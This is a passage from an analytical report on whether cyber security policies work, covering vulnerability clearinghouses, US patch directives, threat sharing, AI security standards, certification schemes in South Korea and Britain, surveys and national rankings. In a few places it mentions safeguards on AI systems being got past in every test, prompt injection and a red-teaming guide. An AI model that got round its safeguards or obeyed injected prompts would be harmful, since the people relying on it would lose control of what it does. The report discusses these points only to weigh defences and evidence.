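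Companies also worry about lawsuits over what they share. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some lawsuits, but National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) warned at the launch that Congress had authorised the main protections only until 30 September 2026. A company's lawyers are unlikely to approve a long-term commitment that relies on protections that may expire.

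The critics disagree about how useful Gold Eagle is. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, sees no need for it, because private groups already coordinate disclosure and Congress gave the government's part of the job to CISA. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, a software security firm with its own coordination project, thinks the government could be very useful in telling people which flaws matter and what to do about them. Officials know which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, which a volunteer maintainer can't know. That seems the best argument for a government clearinghouse, though it supports having the government rank flaws more than find them.

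A central store of unfixed flaws is also a security risk, because it would be valuable to any hostile intelligence service. China's compulsory reporting creates such a store for its own state. Gold Eagle would hold fewer flaws, because most researchers will still report directly to maintainers, but anyone who broke in would still get a list of unfixed flaws in important American software.

There are few results so far. In July the White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle had begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities from several industries, and in August CISA released the software that screens reports. Neither announcement included the number of reports or patches, or any estimate of time saved. Moussouris urged officials to establish a baseline straight away, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". Officials would need at least the median time from report to patch, both for flaws that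 go through the clearinghouse and for similar flaws that researchers report directly.

### Patch deadlines for American agencies

CISA can set patch deadlines for the government's own systems through binding directives. The first came in 2015, when the Department of Homeland Security gave agencies 30 days to fix critical flaws in their internet-facing systems. The Government Accountability Office's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020) found that agencies fixed about 2,500 of 3,600 flaws on time over four years, or 69%. The share reached 87% in 2017 and later fell, which officials blamed on a 35-day government shutdown.

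This is better evidence than most, because the department confirmed the repairs with its own scans. The auditors found that for some of its other directives it had relied on what agencies told it. But as in Britain, there was no comparison group, and the audit measured whether agencies met deadlines, not whether they had fewer break-ins.

In November 2021, CISA began publishing a list of flaws that attackers had already used, with a deadline for fixing each one, usually two or three weeks. Federal agencies must meet the deadlines, and companies can use the list as free advice. CISA said in 2023 that federal agencies fixed listed flaws an average of nine days faster than unlisted ones, and 36 days faster on internet-facing systems. But because attackers are already using the listed flaws, suppliers and the press are usually warning about them too, so agencies would probably have hurried without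 an order.

A 2024 study by Bitsight, which sells security ratings, found that organisations of all kinds fixed half of the flaws on CISA's list within 174 days, compared with 621 days for flaws not on it. Federal agencies, which are legally required to meet CISA's deadlines, were more likely to do so than other organisations. The gap is a rough estimate of the effect of the legal duty, though agencies also differ from companies in their budgets, staff and help from CISA. The 174-day median across all organisations suggests that a list alone does not get most flaws fixed quickly.

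CISA replaced these rules on 10 June 2026. CISA (2026) says the new directive makes agencies fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off the less dangerous ones. The deadline depends on four questions:

- Is the affected system exposed to the internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of exploited flaws?
- Can an attacker fully automate the attack?
- How much control would the attacker gain?

A flaw that is serious on all four criteria needs fixing within three days. Less serious ones get two weeks or two months, according to Paubox, an email security company. Three days is very short if the patch might break a system that pays benefits, and some flaws may have no patch.

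Agencies have 180 days to start meeting the new deadlines, according to CyberScoop, which gives them until 7 December 2026, so there are no results yet. The average time to fix all flaws may well rise even if the policy works, because agencies are now allowed to leave minor flaws for longer. The time taken to fix the most dangerous flaws will be a better measure of the policy's effect.

The directive could also produce data closer to a measure of security outcomes, because it requires agencies to check whether attackers got in through the worst flaws before they were repaired. If CISA published how many of these checks found an intruder, and how long the flaw had been open in each case, outsiders could see whether faster patching keeps attackers out.

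### Sharing threat data

Governments also try to prevent breaches by passing on warning signs, such as the internet addresses an attacker uses. The 2015 information-sharing law led to Automated Indicator Sharing, a free CISA service that sends these signs from one organisation's computers to another's. In theory, signs from the first victim protect everyone else.

The number of indicators the service shared fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, according to the Department of Homeland Security inspector general's report *CISA Faces Challenges Sharing Cyber Threat Information as Required by the Cybersecurity Act of 2015* (2024). This was mainly because one important federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns about its own system. Participation had also fallen, and CISA had no strategy for recruiting or keeping contributors. Gold Eagle could be vulnerable in the same way if most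 of its reports come from one or two AI companies.

The number of indicators is also a poor measure of success. The inspector general's earlier audits found that many lacked the context a defender needs to act on them. A bank cannot tell from an address alone whether it belongs to a spy or a spammer or was listed by mistake, and a bank that blocks too many harmless addresses will lose customers.

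There is some evidence that organisations know different things, which is the basic argument for sharing. *A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman and colleagues, 2020) compared the warning signs that two leading commercial services sold to their customers. Both services tracked 22 of the same hacking groups, but on average only 2.5% to 4% of their warning signs for those groups overlapped. Pooling the two lists would therefore nearly double what each customer could see. However, the low overlap may also mean that each service sees only a small part of what the groups do, in which case even the combined list would miss most of it.

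American policy has not been set up to measure whether recipients suffer fewer breaches. In a 2023 report on protecting critical infrastructure, the Government Accountability Office criticised the national cyber security strategy for lacking measures of what information sharing achieves. Nine years earlier, the Heartbleed experiment had shown that such measurement is possible, at least for repairs. It required only a list of vulnerable computers, a random split and a few days' delay before contacting the second group.

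## Standards and certification: do certified organisations suffer fewer breaches?

Customers rarely see how quickly a supplier fixes its security flaws, but they can usually find out whether it holds a security certificate, and many use that to decide whom to trust. If certification works, certified organisations suffer fewer breaches than they would have without it. Nobody can check this for AI systems yet because the standards are too new. There is evidence on ordinary cyber security certificates, but the best-known figures, from South Korea and Britain, seem to contradict each other.

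### From draft to certificate

The European standard for securing AI, EN 304 223, grew out of a voluntary code of practice that the British government published in January 2025. It also builds on guidelines from the NCSC and CISA, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* from techUK, the British technology trade association. ETSI, a European standards body, published a first version as a technical specification in April 2025. After a three-month approval procedure, ETSI adopted the text as a full European standard on 8 December.

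ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to publish it as their own standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. Estonia did so within weeks. Its catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), does not link the standard to any EU directive or regulation, so following it is not an official way to prove compliance with the AI Act. Companies will follow it mainly if their customers ask them to.

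A company that wants to show it meets a standard needs an assessor, who has to turn each requirement into something to check. ETSI has written guidance for this, separate from its standard. An assessor can easily check whether an operator logs what its AI system and users do, as the standard requires. It is much harder to check whether developers have designed a system "to withstand adversarial AI attacks", which the standard also requires. Britain's AI Security Institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, so nobody could meet that requirement in full. An assessor would have to decide whether the developer had tried hard enough.

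Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies organisations for ordinary cyber security. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the science department, DSIT, commissioned from the research firm Pye Tait, describes the process. An organisation answers an online questionnaire about five basic controls, its board approves the answers, and one of more than 340 licensed companies assesses them. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Organisations must renew either certificate every year.

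### What the AI standards ask for

EN 304 223 has 13 principles, which follow an AI system from its design to its disposal. Most of the requirements are for developers, who create or adapt a model, and system operators, who put it to use. For example:

- Developers have to publish cryptographic hashes of the model components they share. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so users can check that they have the genuine version.
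- Developers have to record where they got public training data and how they used it. They would probably discover poisoned data only after training, and the record would help them trace it.
- Developers and operators may give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to work. This limits what an attacker can do after hijacking it.

The standard is less strict on some of the most important points. It recommends but does not require independent security testers and retesting after a major update. Where a model's weights might be confidential, it requires "proportionate protections" without defining them. Operators can also consider the cost of a control and their own tolerance for risk, so two companies could both meet the standard and differ a lot in how hard they are to attack.

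NIST's profile, by Megas and colleagues, applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework is a list of goals that includes keeping an inventory of software, managing the credentials of users and services, and testing backups. For AI, the inventory would also need to cover the models and agents a company runs, including any that staff have started using without telling anyone. Organisations decide for themselves which goals matter most, and NIST does not certify anyone against the framework.

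The profile is still a preliminary draft, which NIST published in December 2025. NIST took comments until the end of January 2026 and held three working sessions in April and May. It still lists the profile's status as "Reviewing Comments". The lawyers Farmer and Abutouq say the next step is an initial public draft.

South Korea's red-teaming guide covers a single activity in more detail. The science ministry and KISA published it in July 2026 for staff who want to run their own AI red team. According to ZDNet Korea, its four stages are planning and forming the team, preparing, carrying out the attacks, and reporting the results. It comes with a checklist, tools and job descriptions for team members. A companion manual sorts threats into five types, such as threats to data and threats involving agents, and has scenarios for eight sectors, including finance and healthcare.

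Both documents are voluntary. The guide is based on a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-7, so the ministry may have to revise the guide when the final standard appears. Firms that sell red-teaming advised on the text, which should have made it more practical, but they also stand to gain if more companies decide they need a red team.

No published study seems to have measured whether an AI-specific standard reduces breaches. That is not surprising, since the deadline for national versions of EN 304 223 passed only two months ago, NIST's profile is unfinished and the Korean guide is five months old. Companies can already get certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, but it covers much more than security. A study would also need a list of organisations that follow the standard and a record of attacks on their AI systems, and the organisations would have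 to agree to appear in both. For now, the only evidence on outcomes concerns general cyber security certificates.

### Breached while certified

South Korea's main certificate is ISMS (information security management system). A longer version, ISMS-P, also covers the handling of personal data. Both follow the international standards ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. Auditors review certified companies every year.

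SK Telecom, KT and Coupang, whose breaches came to light in April, September and November 2025, all held the certificate. So did the credit card company Lotte Card, which hackers also breached that year. Government investigators found that hackers had first got into SK Telecom's systems as early as 2021, so the company must have gone through several reviews while the intruders were inside.

A certified company can suffer a breach because the standard leaves out the weakness the attacker used, the auditor missed it, or the company let its defences slip after the audit. The attacker may also have beaten defences that were as good as anyone could reasonably expect. Each cause calls for a different remedy, but critics cited in Asia Business Daily's *ISMS Reduced to "Formal Certification"... Hacking Surges After Yoon Administration's Simplification Policy* say that nobody goes back after a breach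 to check what the audit missed. The article also reports that no certification or audit body has faced a penalty over the breaches.

A British survey suggests that audits of this kind can miss gaps in basic security. Pye Tait surveyed 53 organisations that held ISO 27001, the standard behind ISMS, but not Cyber Essentials, and 42% of them said they met only some of the five basic controls in Cyber Essentials. The sample is small and the answers were self-reported. But the finding is plausible, because ISO 27001 mainly requires a sound process for managing risks, and a company can have one and still leave an old server unpatched.

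Critics most often quote figures from Jo In-cheol, a Democratic Party legislator, which appear to show that breaches in the first half of 2025 rose by more than 50% at private firms and by more than 75% at certified ones. Jo blames the previous government, which his party opposed, for introducing a simplified certificate with fewer on-site inspections, but his own data weaken that explanation. Between the government before that one and the introduction of the simplified certificate, breaches had already grown 16-fold at certified companies and tripled at private companies in general. The simplified route was also meant for smaller firms, so it can't explain what happened at SK Telecom or KT.

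The 50% rise is also hard to reconcile with the full-year figures. 국가인공지능전략위원회, the presidential committee on AI strategy, cites KISA's count of 1,887 incidents in 2024 and 2,383 in 2025, a rise of 26%. If the 2024 incidents were spread evenly over the year, a 50% rise would mean about 1,415 in the first half of 2025, leaving about 970 for the second half, only slightly more than the 940 or so a year earlier.

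Jo may have compared six months of 2025 with the whole of 2024. If so, firms in general had reached just over half of the previous year's total by the end of June, as in a roughly normal year. Certified firms had reached three-quarters of theirs and were heading for a rise of about 50%. They would still be doing worse than the others, but much less dramatically. The article gives only percentages, so this can't be checked. It is also unclear how many certified firms there were, or whether their breaches rose from 400 to 700 or from four to seven.

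### How a useful certificate can look harmful

Even with exact counts, a higher breach rate among certified firms would not show that certification fails, because the difference could come from which firms chose to get certified (a selection effect).

Certified firms can suffer more breaches than uncertified ones even when certification works, if the firms that get certified are the ones hackers target most. Suppose a country has 1,000 firms that hackers target heavily because they hold millions of customers' records, and 1,000 that hackers mostly ignore. All the targeted firms get certified, which halves their annual risk of a breach from 8% to 4%. None of the other firms get certified, and 1% of them are breached each year. The certified group has 40 breaches that year and the uncertified group has 10, so certified firms are breached four times as often, even though certification prevented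 40 breaches.

South Korea's rules produce this kind of split, since the law requires certificates from larger online companies, which have the most data to steal. Comparing growth rates, as Jo did, removes differences between the groups that stay the same from year to year, but it doesn't correct for attackers changing their targets, and in 2025 they did seem to turn to very large companies. Certified firms may also be better at noticing intrusions, which would raise their recorded breaches further. The figures are therefore about equally consistent with the Korean certificate being useful or useless.

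### From reading documents to live checks

The Korean government concluded that the certificate needed to become much stricter. At a meeting in March 2026, the head of the privacy regulator, Song Kyung-hee, criticised the "snapshot approach" of judging a company by its state on one day (Asia Business Daily, *ISMS and ISMS-P System Improvement Meeting*, 2026). Her commission and the science ministry announced their reform on 10 April.

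The reform mainly changes what auditors look at. If a company has a rule that employees lose their accounts the day they leave, an auditor doing a document check reads the rule and perhaps the forms recording each departure. In a live check, the auditor picks a few people who left last month and asks an administrator to show on screen whether their accounts still work. The reform also adds vulnerability scans and penetration tests, in which testers try to break in.

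Companies must pass a preliminary review before the full audit. According to Shin & Kim, it checks whether the security chief has real authority, whether the company knows which of its systems face the internet, how it protects passwords and whether it manages patches. A company that falls short must fix the problem before it can continue. Three levels of certificate will also replace the single standard, with the strictest applying to telecoms companies and data centres.

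Live checks are harder to fool than document reviews, but they still cover only the systems that the auditor picks, on the day of the visit. A penetration tester may have a week, while SK Telecom's intruders had years. The government therefore also plans regular checks between audits. Live checks may also be less consistent, because two penetration testers can find different flaws in the same network, while two auditors who read the same document will probably agree on what it contains. People at the March meeting asked for technical guidelines for this reason, and auditors are to receive them.

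The government can now also revoke certificates. According to Asia Business Daily's *ISMS-P Certification to Be Revoked for Repeated or Major Personal Data Breaches*, a certified company will in principle lose its certificate after a legal violation that harms more than 10 million people, a threshold that the leaks at SK Telecom and Coupang both exceeded. Other grounds are repeated violations, and intentional or grossly negligent ones with a large social impact. Auditing bodies face milder pressure, since a poor reliability rating will affect how much work they get.

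Companies that the law requires to be certified have a year after revocation before they must reapply, and they are not fined for being uncertified during that year. This gives them time to fix their problems properly, but the companies with the worst records will also go a year without the checks that everyone else faces.

The stricter monitoring and grounds for revocation were due to take effect in the second half of 2026, and the new levels and wider duty to get certified in 2027. No one will be able to compare a full year of breaches under the new system with a year under the old one until 2028 at the earliest.

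### Britain's 92%

The evidence for Cyber Essentials looks good, unlike the Korean evidence. In October 2024 Feryal Clark, then the cyber security minister, said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. She said the government had always believed that the scheme worked, but "we can now prove that it does" (Clark, in *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*).

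The figure comes from the provider of the free cyber insurance that organisations receive with the certificate, according to *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a post by Anne W, an official at the NCSC. Neither she nor Clark explained how the provider calculated it or how many claims it was based on. The reported reduction has also grown quickly, from 60% for small and medium-sized firms in the NCSC's annual review (2022) to 80% in the next review. Claims are rare, so a few more or fewer could change the percentage considerably.

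Officials have since repeated the 92% figure as if it were settled. DSIT's *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025) applies it to organisations with the "controls in place", a larger group than those with a certificate. A later UK government press release gives 92% as last year's figure and says this is "proving it works". Either the rate was the same in different years, or the government reused the old number.

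DSIT describes the 80% figure as a comparison with organisations that had the same insurance policy but no certificate. This is better than comparing certified firms with the whole economy, because the policy terms are the same. But the two groups probably got their insurance in different ways. Certified organisations get the policy automatically, and some may forget they have it. An uncertified firm presumably bought it, and people who buy insurance are more likely than average to expect trouble. Both effects would reduce claims among certified firms relative to the others, even if the two groups suffered the same number of breaches.

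Selection could also make the scheme look more effective than it is, whereas in the Korean figures it makes certification look less effective. Suppose that 10% of careless firms claim each year, and that 1.6% of careful firms would do so without a certificate. Suppose also that all the careful firms get certified and none of the careless ones do. If the certificate did nothing, certified firms would still make 84% fewer claims than uncertified ones. If it halved their risk, their rate would fall to 0.8%, and the insurer would report 92% fewer claims. The certificate would have prevented only half of its holders' claims, which is still a good result for a cheap scheme.

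There is some evidence that careful firms are more likely to apply for certification. Certificate holders told Pye Tait that they would very probably have put the controls in place anyway, and the evaluators suggested that such organisations may already have been more security-minded.

Some organisations join because they have been attacked. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) interviews the same medium-sized and large organisations in different years. Those that had suffered an incident with real consequences were more likely to have improved on the five controls by the next interview. Incidents that did no harm made no clear difference. A survey taken at a single time would therefore find many past victims among organisations with good controls, even though the attacks came before the controls improved. If past victims are also more likely to be attacked again,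 this would make the scheme look worse than it is. It is unclear which of these biases is larger, but the insurance figure can't be read as the effect of the certificate.

### What the official evaluation measured

The government published Pye Tait's evaluation on the day of Clark's speech. Pye Tait surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate, asking about their understanding, confidence and behaviour. It did not try to count attacks, because many organisations have few or none and victims may be reluctant to disclose them.

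The two groups were not very comparable. The companies that issue certificates sent an online survey to their own customers, while the other group mostly answered by telephone, and only 6% of the organisations called took part. The evaluators adjusted the second group's results for size and nation but could not match the organisations in more detail. They considered surveying organisations before and after certification, which would have removed most of the selection problem, but chose to compare the two groups instead, partly because it was quicker.

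Certificate holders were more worried about falling victim to an attack than other organisations were (5.8 out of 10 versus 3.7). The evaluators saw this as a sign that the scheme raises awareness. Another possible explanation is that worried organisations are more likely to seek a certificate.

Certified and uncertified organisations were about equally confident in their own security. This could count against the scheme, but the evaluators thought the uncertified group was overconfident. They may be right, since some certificate holders said in interviews that getting certified had revealed gaps they had not known about. However, Clark told her audience that the scheme works, citing as evidence that 82% of holders were confident in the controls. That figure is not good evidence if similar confidence among uncertified organisations is treated as a bias.

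The better evidence comes from technical analysis of the controls. In *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (2015), Such and colleagues assessed whether the five controls would stop attacks on 200 vulnerabilities that could be exploited over the internet. The controls dealt with 99% of them, compared with none when the controls were absent. The same group later analysed 20 real small and medium-sized firms, where the controls fully dealt with 69% of 137 vulnerabilities and partly dealt with another 29%. The second result is probably closer to what a typical firm can expect. Both results depend on the firm applying the controls properly, and neither covers attacks in which a caller persuades an employee to give up a password.

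The five controls are firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malware, and timely software updates. None of them was designed for AI systems, and they won't stop a prompt injection. Limits on accounts could reduce the damage if a company applied them to its AI agents as well as its staff, which is close to what EN 304 223 requires. The controls should also help against attackers who use AI, because an outdated server is equally vulnerable to a person and an AI agent.

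About 31,300 of roughly 5.6 million organisations held Cyber Essentials in the year to February 2024. Nearly a third of large businesses were certified, but only 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* pointed out that ministers were celebrating the scheme while attacks were at record levels. But with so few organisations certified, even a very effective scheme would hardly have changed the national total of attacks.

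### Firms that had no choice

Studying organisations that got certified because they had to would reduce the selection effect. In Pye Tait's survey, 35% of holders gave a requirement in government contracts as their main reason for first getting certified. These organisations are less likely to be unusually careful than those that volunteered. If the insurer asked each customer why it had applied, it could compare claims from this group with claims from uncertified firms of the same size and industry. A large gap would be much better evidence than the 92% figure. Some bias would remain, because firms that win government contracts differ from those that don't.

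South Korea will have a better opportunity to test whether certification reduces breaches in 2027, when the duty to hold an ISMS-P certificate will extend to large companies that handle personal data. The government will define "large" by revenue and the amount of data. A company just above the threshold should be much like one just below it, except that it must be certified. If the companies just above suffered fewer breaches over the next few years, certification would be the likely reason. Few companies may be close to the threshold, so the result could be uncertain. The comparison would also require the government to publish the number of companies and breaches in each group.

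## Surveys, incident counts and country rankings

Few organisations hold a security certificate, so governments use surveys to find out how secure the rest are. They also count the incidents that victims report, and international bodies score countries on their policies. Nearly all these figures cover cyber security in general, and the British survey is one of the few with separate figures for AI.

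### How many organisations use AI and protect it

For DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the research firm Ipsos questioned a random sample of 2,112 businesses and 1,085 charities between August and December 2025. It left out sole traders and most public bodies. About 21% of the businesses, and 45% of the large ones, had adopted some AI tools. Another 10% of businesses were adopting AI or actively considering it. Of these two groups combined, 24% had security practices for managing the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

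The 24% is a share of a group that includes businesses only considering AI, and it equals about 7% of all businesses. Even if all of these businesses already used AI, they would be about a third of the 21% that do, so at least two-thirds of the businesses with AI tools reported no security practices for them.

The true share may be higher, because estimates of AI use depend on who answers and how the question is worded. In the UK government's *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), 41% of businesses that handle digitised data used AI for at least one purpose, or about 35% of all businesses. Among large businesses, 82% did, nearly double DSIT's figure. DSIT surveys the person most responsible for cyber security, who may not know which tools colleagues use, and security staff can't protect tools they don't know about.

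South Korea's survey is larger but less useful for AI. The science ministry and an industry association surveyed 5,500 companies with at least ten employees and 3,000 internet users, and published the results in March 2026. Digital Today reports that 80.6% of the companies called information security important and 54.8% had a budget for it, but its account includes no figures on AI.

### How many suffer attacks

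| | Britain | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses surveyed | 2,112 | 5,500 |
| Identified an attack or incident | 43% | 0.2% |
| Did not know whether they had been breached | No figure | 7.5% |
| Reported it outside the organisation | 40% of those affected | 31.4% of those affected |
| Had adopted AI tools | 21% | No figure |

Much of the 200-fold gap between the Korean and British incident rates comes from what each survey counts rather than from differences in security. The British figure includes phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive message, and 51% of the affected businesses had experienced no other kind of attack. Only 19% of affected businesses, or about 8% of all businesses, reported any negative outcome.

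Even 8% is 40 times the Korean rate, and the Korean survey leaves out the smallest firms, which in Britain report the fewest attacks. Poor detection probably explains some of the remaining gap. For every Korean company that knew of an incident, about 37 didn't know whether they had suffered one. The survey also found too few victims to tell us much about them, since 0.2% of 5,500 companies is 11. The finding that 31.4% of victims reported the incident seems to rest on a handful of answers.

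The British survey is better for tracking one country over time because Ipsos asks much the same questions each year. The share of businesses that identified an attack fell from 50% in 2023/24 to 43% in 2024/25 and stayed there. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, hit 1% of businesses, down from 3% the year before.

Respondents can also be wrong about their own security. In DSIT's sample, 5% of businesses said they held a Cyber Essentials certificate. The sample represents about 1.4 million businesses, which would mean about 70,000 holders, but the scheme had only about 31,300 holders of all kinds in early 2024. The scheme has probably grown since, but some respondents may well have claimed a certificate they didn't have. If people make mistakes about a certificate, they probably also overstate something as vague as "practices" for managing AI risks.

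### The size of the security industry

Governments sometimes cite growth in their security industries as a success. A study for the UK government counted about 2,165 British cyber security firms in 2025, with about 67,300 staff and annual revenue of £13.2bn. In South Korea, companies that publish their security spending invested 2.4 trillion won, 14.3% more than a year earlier, and increased their security staff by 11%, according to Asia Business Daily's *This Year’s Information Security Disclosure Companies Invest 2.4 Trillion Won* (2025).

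These figures measure what a country puts into security. Industry revenue can even grow because security has got worse, for example if more companies suffer ransomware attacks and pay consultants to restore their systems.

In South Korea, KT, LG Uplus and Coupang had all published their security spending and appointed a security chief before they were breached in 2025. The presidential committee on AI strategy (국가인공지능전략위원회) concludes that the rules requiring these steps have increased budgets and staff without guaranteeing the quality of the defence.

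Some of what companies call security spending has little to do with hackers. In the Korean survey, 57.4% of the companies with a security budget spent some of it on video surveillance such as CCTV, twice the share that bought information security products.

### Why incident counts rise

Reported cyber incidents in South Korea rose 26%, from 1,887 in 2024 to 2,383 in 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Cyber Incident Reports Up 26% Last Year* (2026). The count depends on how many attacks happen, how many victims notice them and how many of those victims tell the authorities.

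Most of the increase came in the second half of 2025. The law firm Shin & Kim (2025) gives official first-half figures of 899 for 2024 and 1,034 for 2025, a rise of 15%. Subtracting these from the annual totals leaves 988 for the second half of 2024 and 1,349 for the second half of 2025, a rise of 37%.

The 1,034 incidents are 55% of the total for all of 2024, which suggests that the legislator Jo In-cheol compared a six-month count with a full-year count when he claimed a rise of more than 50%.

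Better reporting alone could have produced the 26% rise. If Korean companies noticed about 6,000 incidents in each year and reported 31.4% of them in 2024, as in the survey, the authorities would have received about 1,880 reports. If companies reported 40% in 2025, the total would have been 2,400. The breach at SK Telecom was national news from April, and KT's followed in September, so other companies may have checked their systems more carefully or worried more about being caught hiding incidents. Attacks probably increased too, but nobody can tell from the count how much of the rise they explain.

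Britain's best-known count covers only the nationally significant incidents that its National Cyber Security Centre handles. The Cabinet Office reports that these more than doubled in a year to over 200. Reporting habits probably affect this count less than others, because a company whose factories have stopped can hardly hide it. But the centre decides which incidents qualify, and it may hear of more of them as more victims ask it for help.

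This doubling is consistent with the survey, in which the share of businesses attacked stayed at 43%. Even if all the victims of 200 major incidents were businesses, a random sample of 2,112 from 1.4 million businesses would on average include fewer than one of those victims. Ipsos oversamples large firms, which makes including a victim slightly more likely. The survey can therefore miss a rise in major incidents. Changes in the attacks that most businesses face may not show up in the centre's count.

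Incident counts are even harder to compare between countries. *Managerial Insights on Investment Strategy in Cybersecurity* (2025), a survey of companies in several countries, found that American firms reported the most incidents over five years, followed by British ones, and that Italian and other European firms reported fewer. It warns that the lower figures may reflect weaker detection.

### How the ITU scores countries

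The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, avoids incident counts and scores what governments have put in place. ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024* (2024) covers 194 countries and gives each up to 20 points in five areas:

- laws on cyber crime, data protection and critical infrastructure
- technical bodies such as a national incident response team
- national strategies and the agencies responsible for them
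- training, education and awareness campaigns
- cooperation between agencies, with companies and with other countries

A government official answers 83 questions, 82 of which are scored. A "yes" earns 1, "partial" 0.5 and "no" 0. Each question has a weight, and the score for an area is 20 times the weighted average of the answers. If an area had four equally weighted questions and a country answered yes, yes, partial and no, it would score 20 × (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 4, or 12.5 points. In the total, a high score in one area can offset a low score in another.

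ITU staff check the evidence behind each answer, but a single document, web link, video or photo is enough for full marks, according to ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index 2024 Frequently Asked Questions* (2024). A law counts whether or not anyone enforces it. The weight of each policy is the average of what about 140 experts recommended, and about 90% of those experts worked for the governments being scored.

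The average score was 65.7 out of 100, and 46 countries scored at least 95, which put them in the top tier. They include Bangladesh, Pakistan, Rwanda and Tanzania as well as the United States and Britain. Israel, Switzerland and Canada are in the second tier, and New Zealand is in the third with Myanmar. The ranking makes sense as a list of which countries have the most policies in place, but few security specialists would use it to decide where to keep their data.

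In its questions and answers, the ITU lists "A country that scores high in the GCI is more cybersecure" as an example of an incorrect statement. The correct version is that the country has more measures in place. The index is therefore useful for its stated purpose, which is to help governments see which laws or agencies they lack.

### South Korea's score before the breaches

South Korea scored at least 95 points in the 2024 edition, which put it in the top tier. That edition used data from 2023 and 2024, and the breaches at SK Telecom, KT, Coupang and the government's own network came to light in 2025. Hackers had been inside SK Telecom, the country's largest mobile network, since 2021, so they were already there when the data was collected.

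South Korea had the laws, the response team and the strategy, so the breaches don't show that the ITU scored it wrongly. The score doesn't depend on whether attackers succeed, so the ITU could have given the same score a year later. One country's bad year also can't show that such policies are useless, because nobody knows how many breaches South Korea would have had without them.

The test does show that the score is a poor guide to the risk of a major breach, but people still use it as one. *International Cyber Operations Doctrines and Capabilities of the Republic of Korea* (2026) cites the index among assessments that recognise the country's "robust defensive posture". The UN's disarmament research institute published the paper five months after the South Korean government admitted its own breach.

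The National Cyber Security Index's *Korea (Republic of)* (2025) rated the country lower, placing it 34th with 83.33 points out of 100 on 30 April 2025, days after the SK Telecom breach became public. Like the other index, it awards points for measures such as laws, strategies and official appointments, so its lower score was not a warning of the breach. The two scores differ mainly because the indexes cover different policies.

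Governments are answering the questionnaire for the next edition between August and December 2026, and the ITU's *Invitation to participate in the sixth edition of the Global Cybersecurity Index* (2026) gives late 2027 as the tentative publication date. The ITU changes its questions between editions, so a country's score may change even if the country has done nothing different.

### Do countries with better policies suffer less?

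To find out whether policies improve security, researchers need to compare them with a measure of harm that works the same way everywhere. Malware infections come closest, because software can detect them without waiting for victims to report them. iTnews' *Poor countries suffer more from malware* describes an older study based on Microsoft's malware removal tool, which ran about 600 million times a month on computers around the world. The study found a strong correlation between infection levels and whether countries had joined the Council of Europe's convention on cyber crime or a voluntary code of conduct. The researchers cautioned that infection levels don't measure the damage done.

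The main problem is that countries with good policies also tend to be rich, and measuring a large number of computers does not solve it. The World Economic Forum (2024) published an analysis by SecurityScorecard, a company that sells security ratings, of 6.3 million organisations in 189 countries. A region's average security score was strongly correlated with its income per person. Richer organisations can replace old computers and hire security staff whatever treaties their government has signed.

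Suppose ten rich countries have signed a treaty and have five infected computers per thousand, while ten poor countries have not signed and have 15 per thousand. The treaty would appear to cut infections by two-thirds even if it did nothing. Researchers can normally adjust for wealth, but here they could not compare countries of similar wealth with and without the treaty.

The choice of measure can also reverse the result. *Assessing the Macro-Level Correlates of Malware Infections Using a Routine Activities Framework*, a peer-reviewed study, counted infections listed in an open repository and found more in countries with better technological infrastructure and more political freedom. Such countries have more computers to infect and probably more people who look for infections and publish what they find. A rate per computer, unlike a raw count, corrects for the number of computers.

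Policy can change what people record. *The Role of Cybersecurity in Economic Performance* (2024), a World Bank study, used more than 10,000 disclosed incidents in 190 countries and 21 industries, and data on governments' cybersecurity commitments. It found that industries with the same exposure to incidents performed better in countries with stronger commitments. To get closer to cause and effect, it used an instrumental variable, an outside factor that should affect the result only through the variable being studied.

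This is some evidence that national policies help economies cope with attacks, but the study measured economic performance, not the number of breaches. Disclosed incidents would be a poor measure of breaches, because a law that makes companies disclose breaches raises both a country's score and its number of recorded incidents. A useful policy could therefore appear to cause attacks.

Following countries over time removes some of these problems. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (2016) assessed a Dutch scheme against botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control. It counted the internet addresses that showed signs of infection each day, adjusted for the number of internet users, and compared the Netherlands with 61 other countries, especially eight at a similar level of development. It also examined whether the Netherlands was improving faster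 than the others.

National wealth changes slowly, so it would explain little of any extra improvement in the Netherlands. The infection data also don't depend on victims' willingness to report. However, another Dutch policy introduced at the same time could still explain the improvement.

This would be hard to repeat for AI systems. Outside researchers can count infected computers by country because these often contact servers they can monitor, but a stolen model or hijacked AI agent may leave traces only in its owner's logs. Until owners have to report such incidents in a common format, a national ranking of AI security could be based on little more than policies and spending.

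## Case reports: AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026

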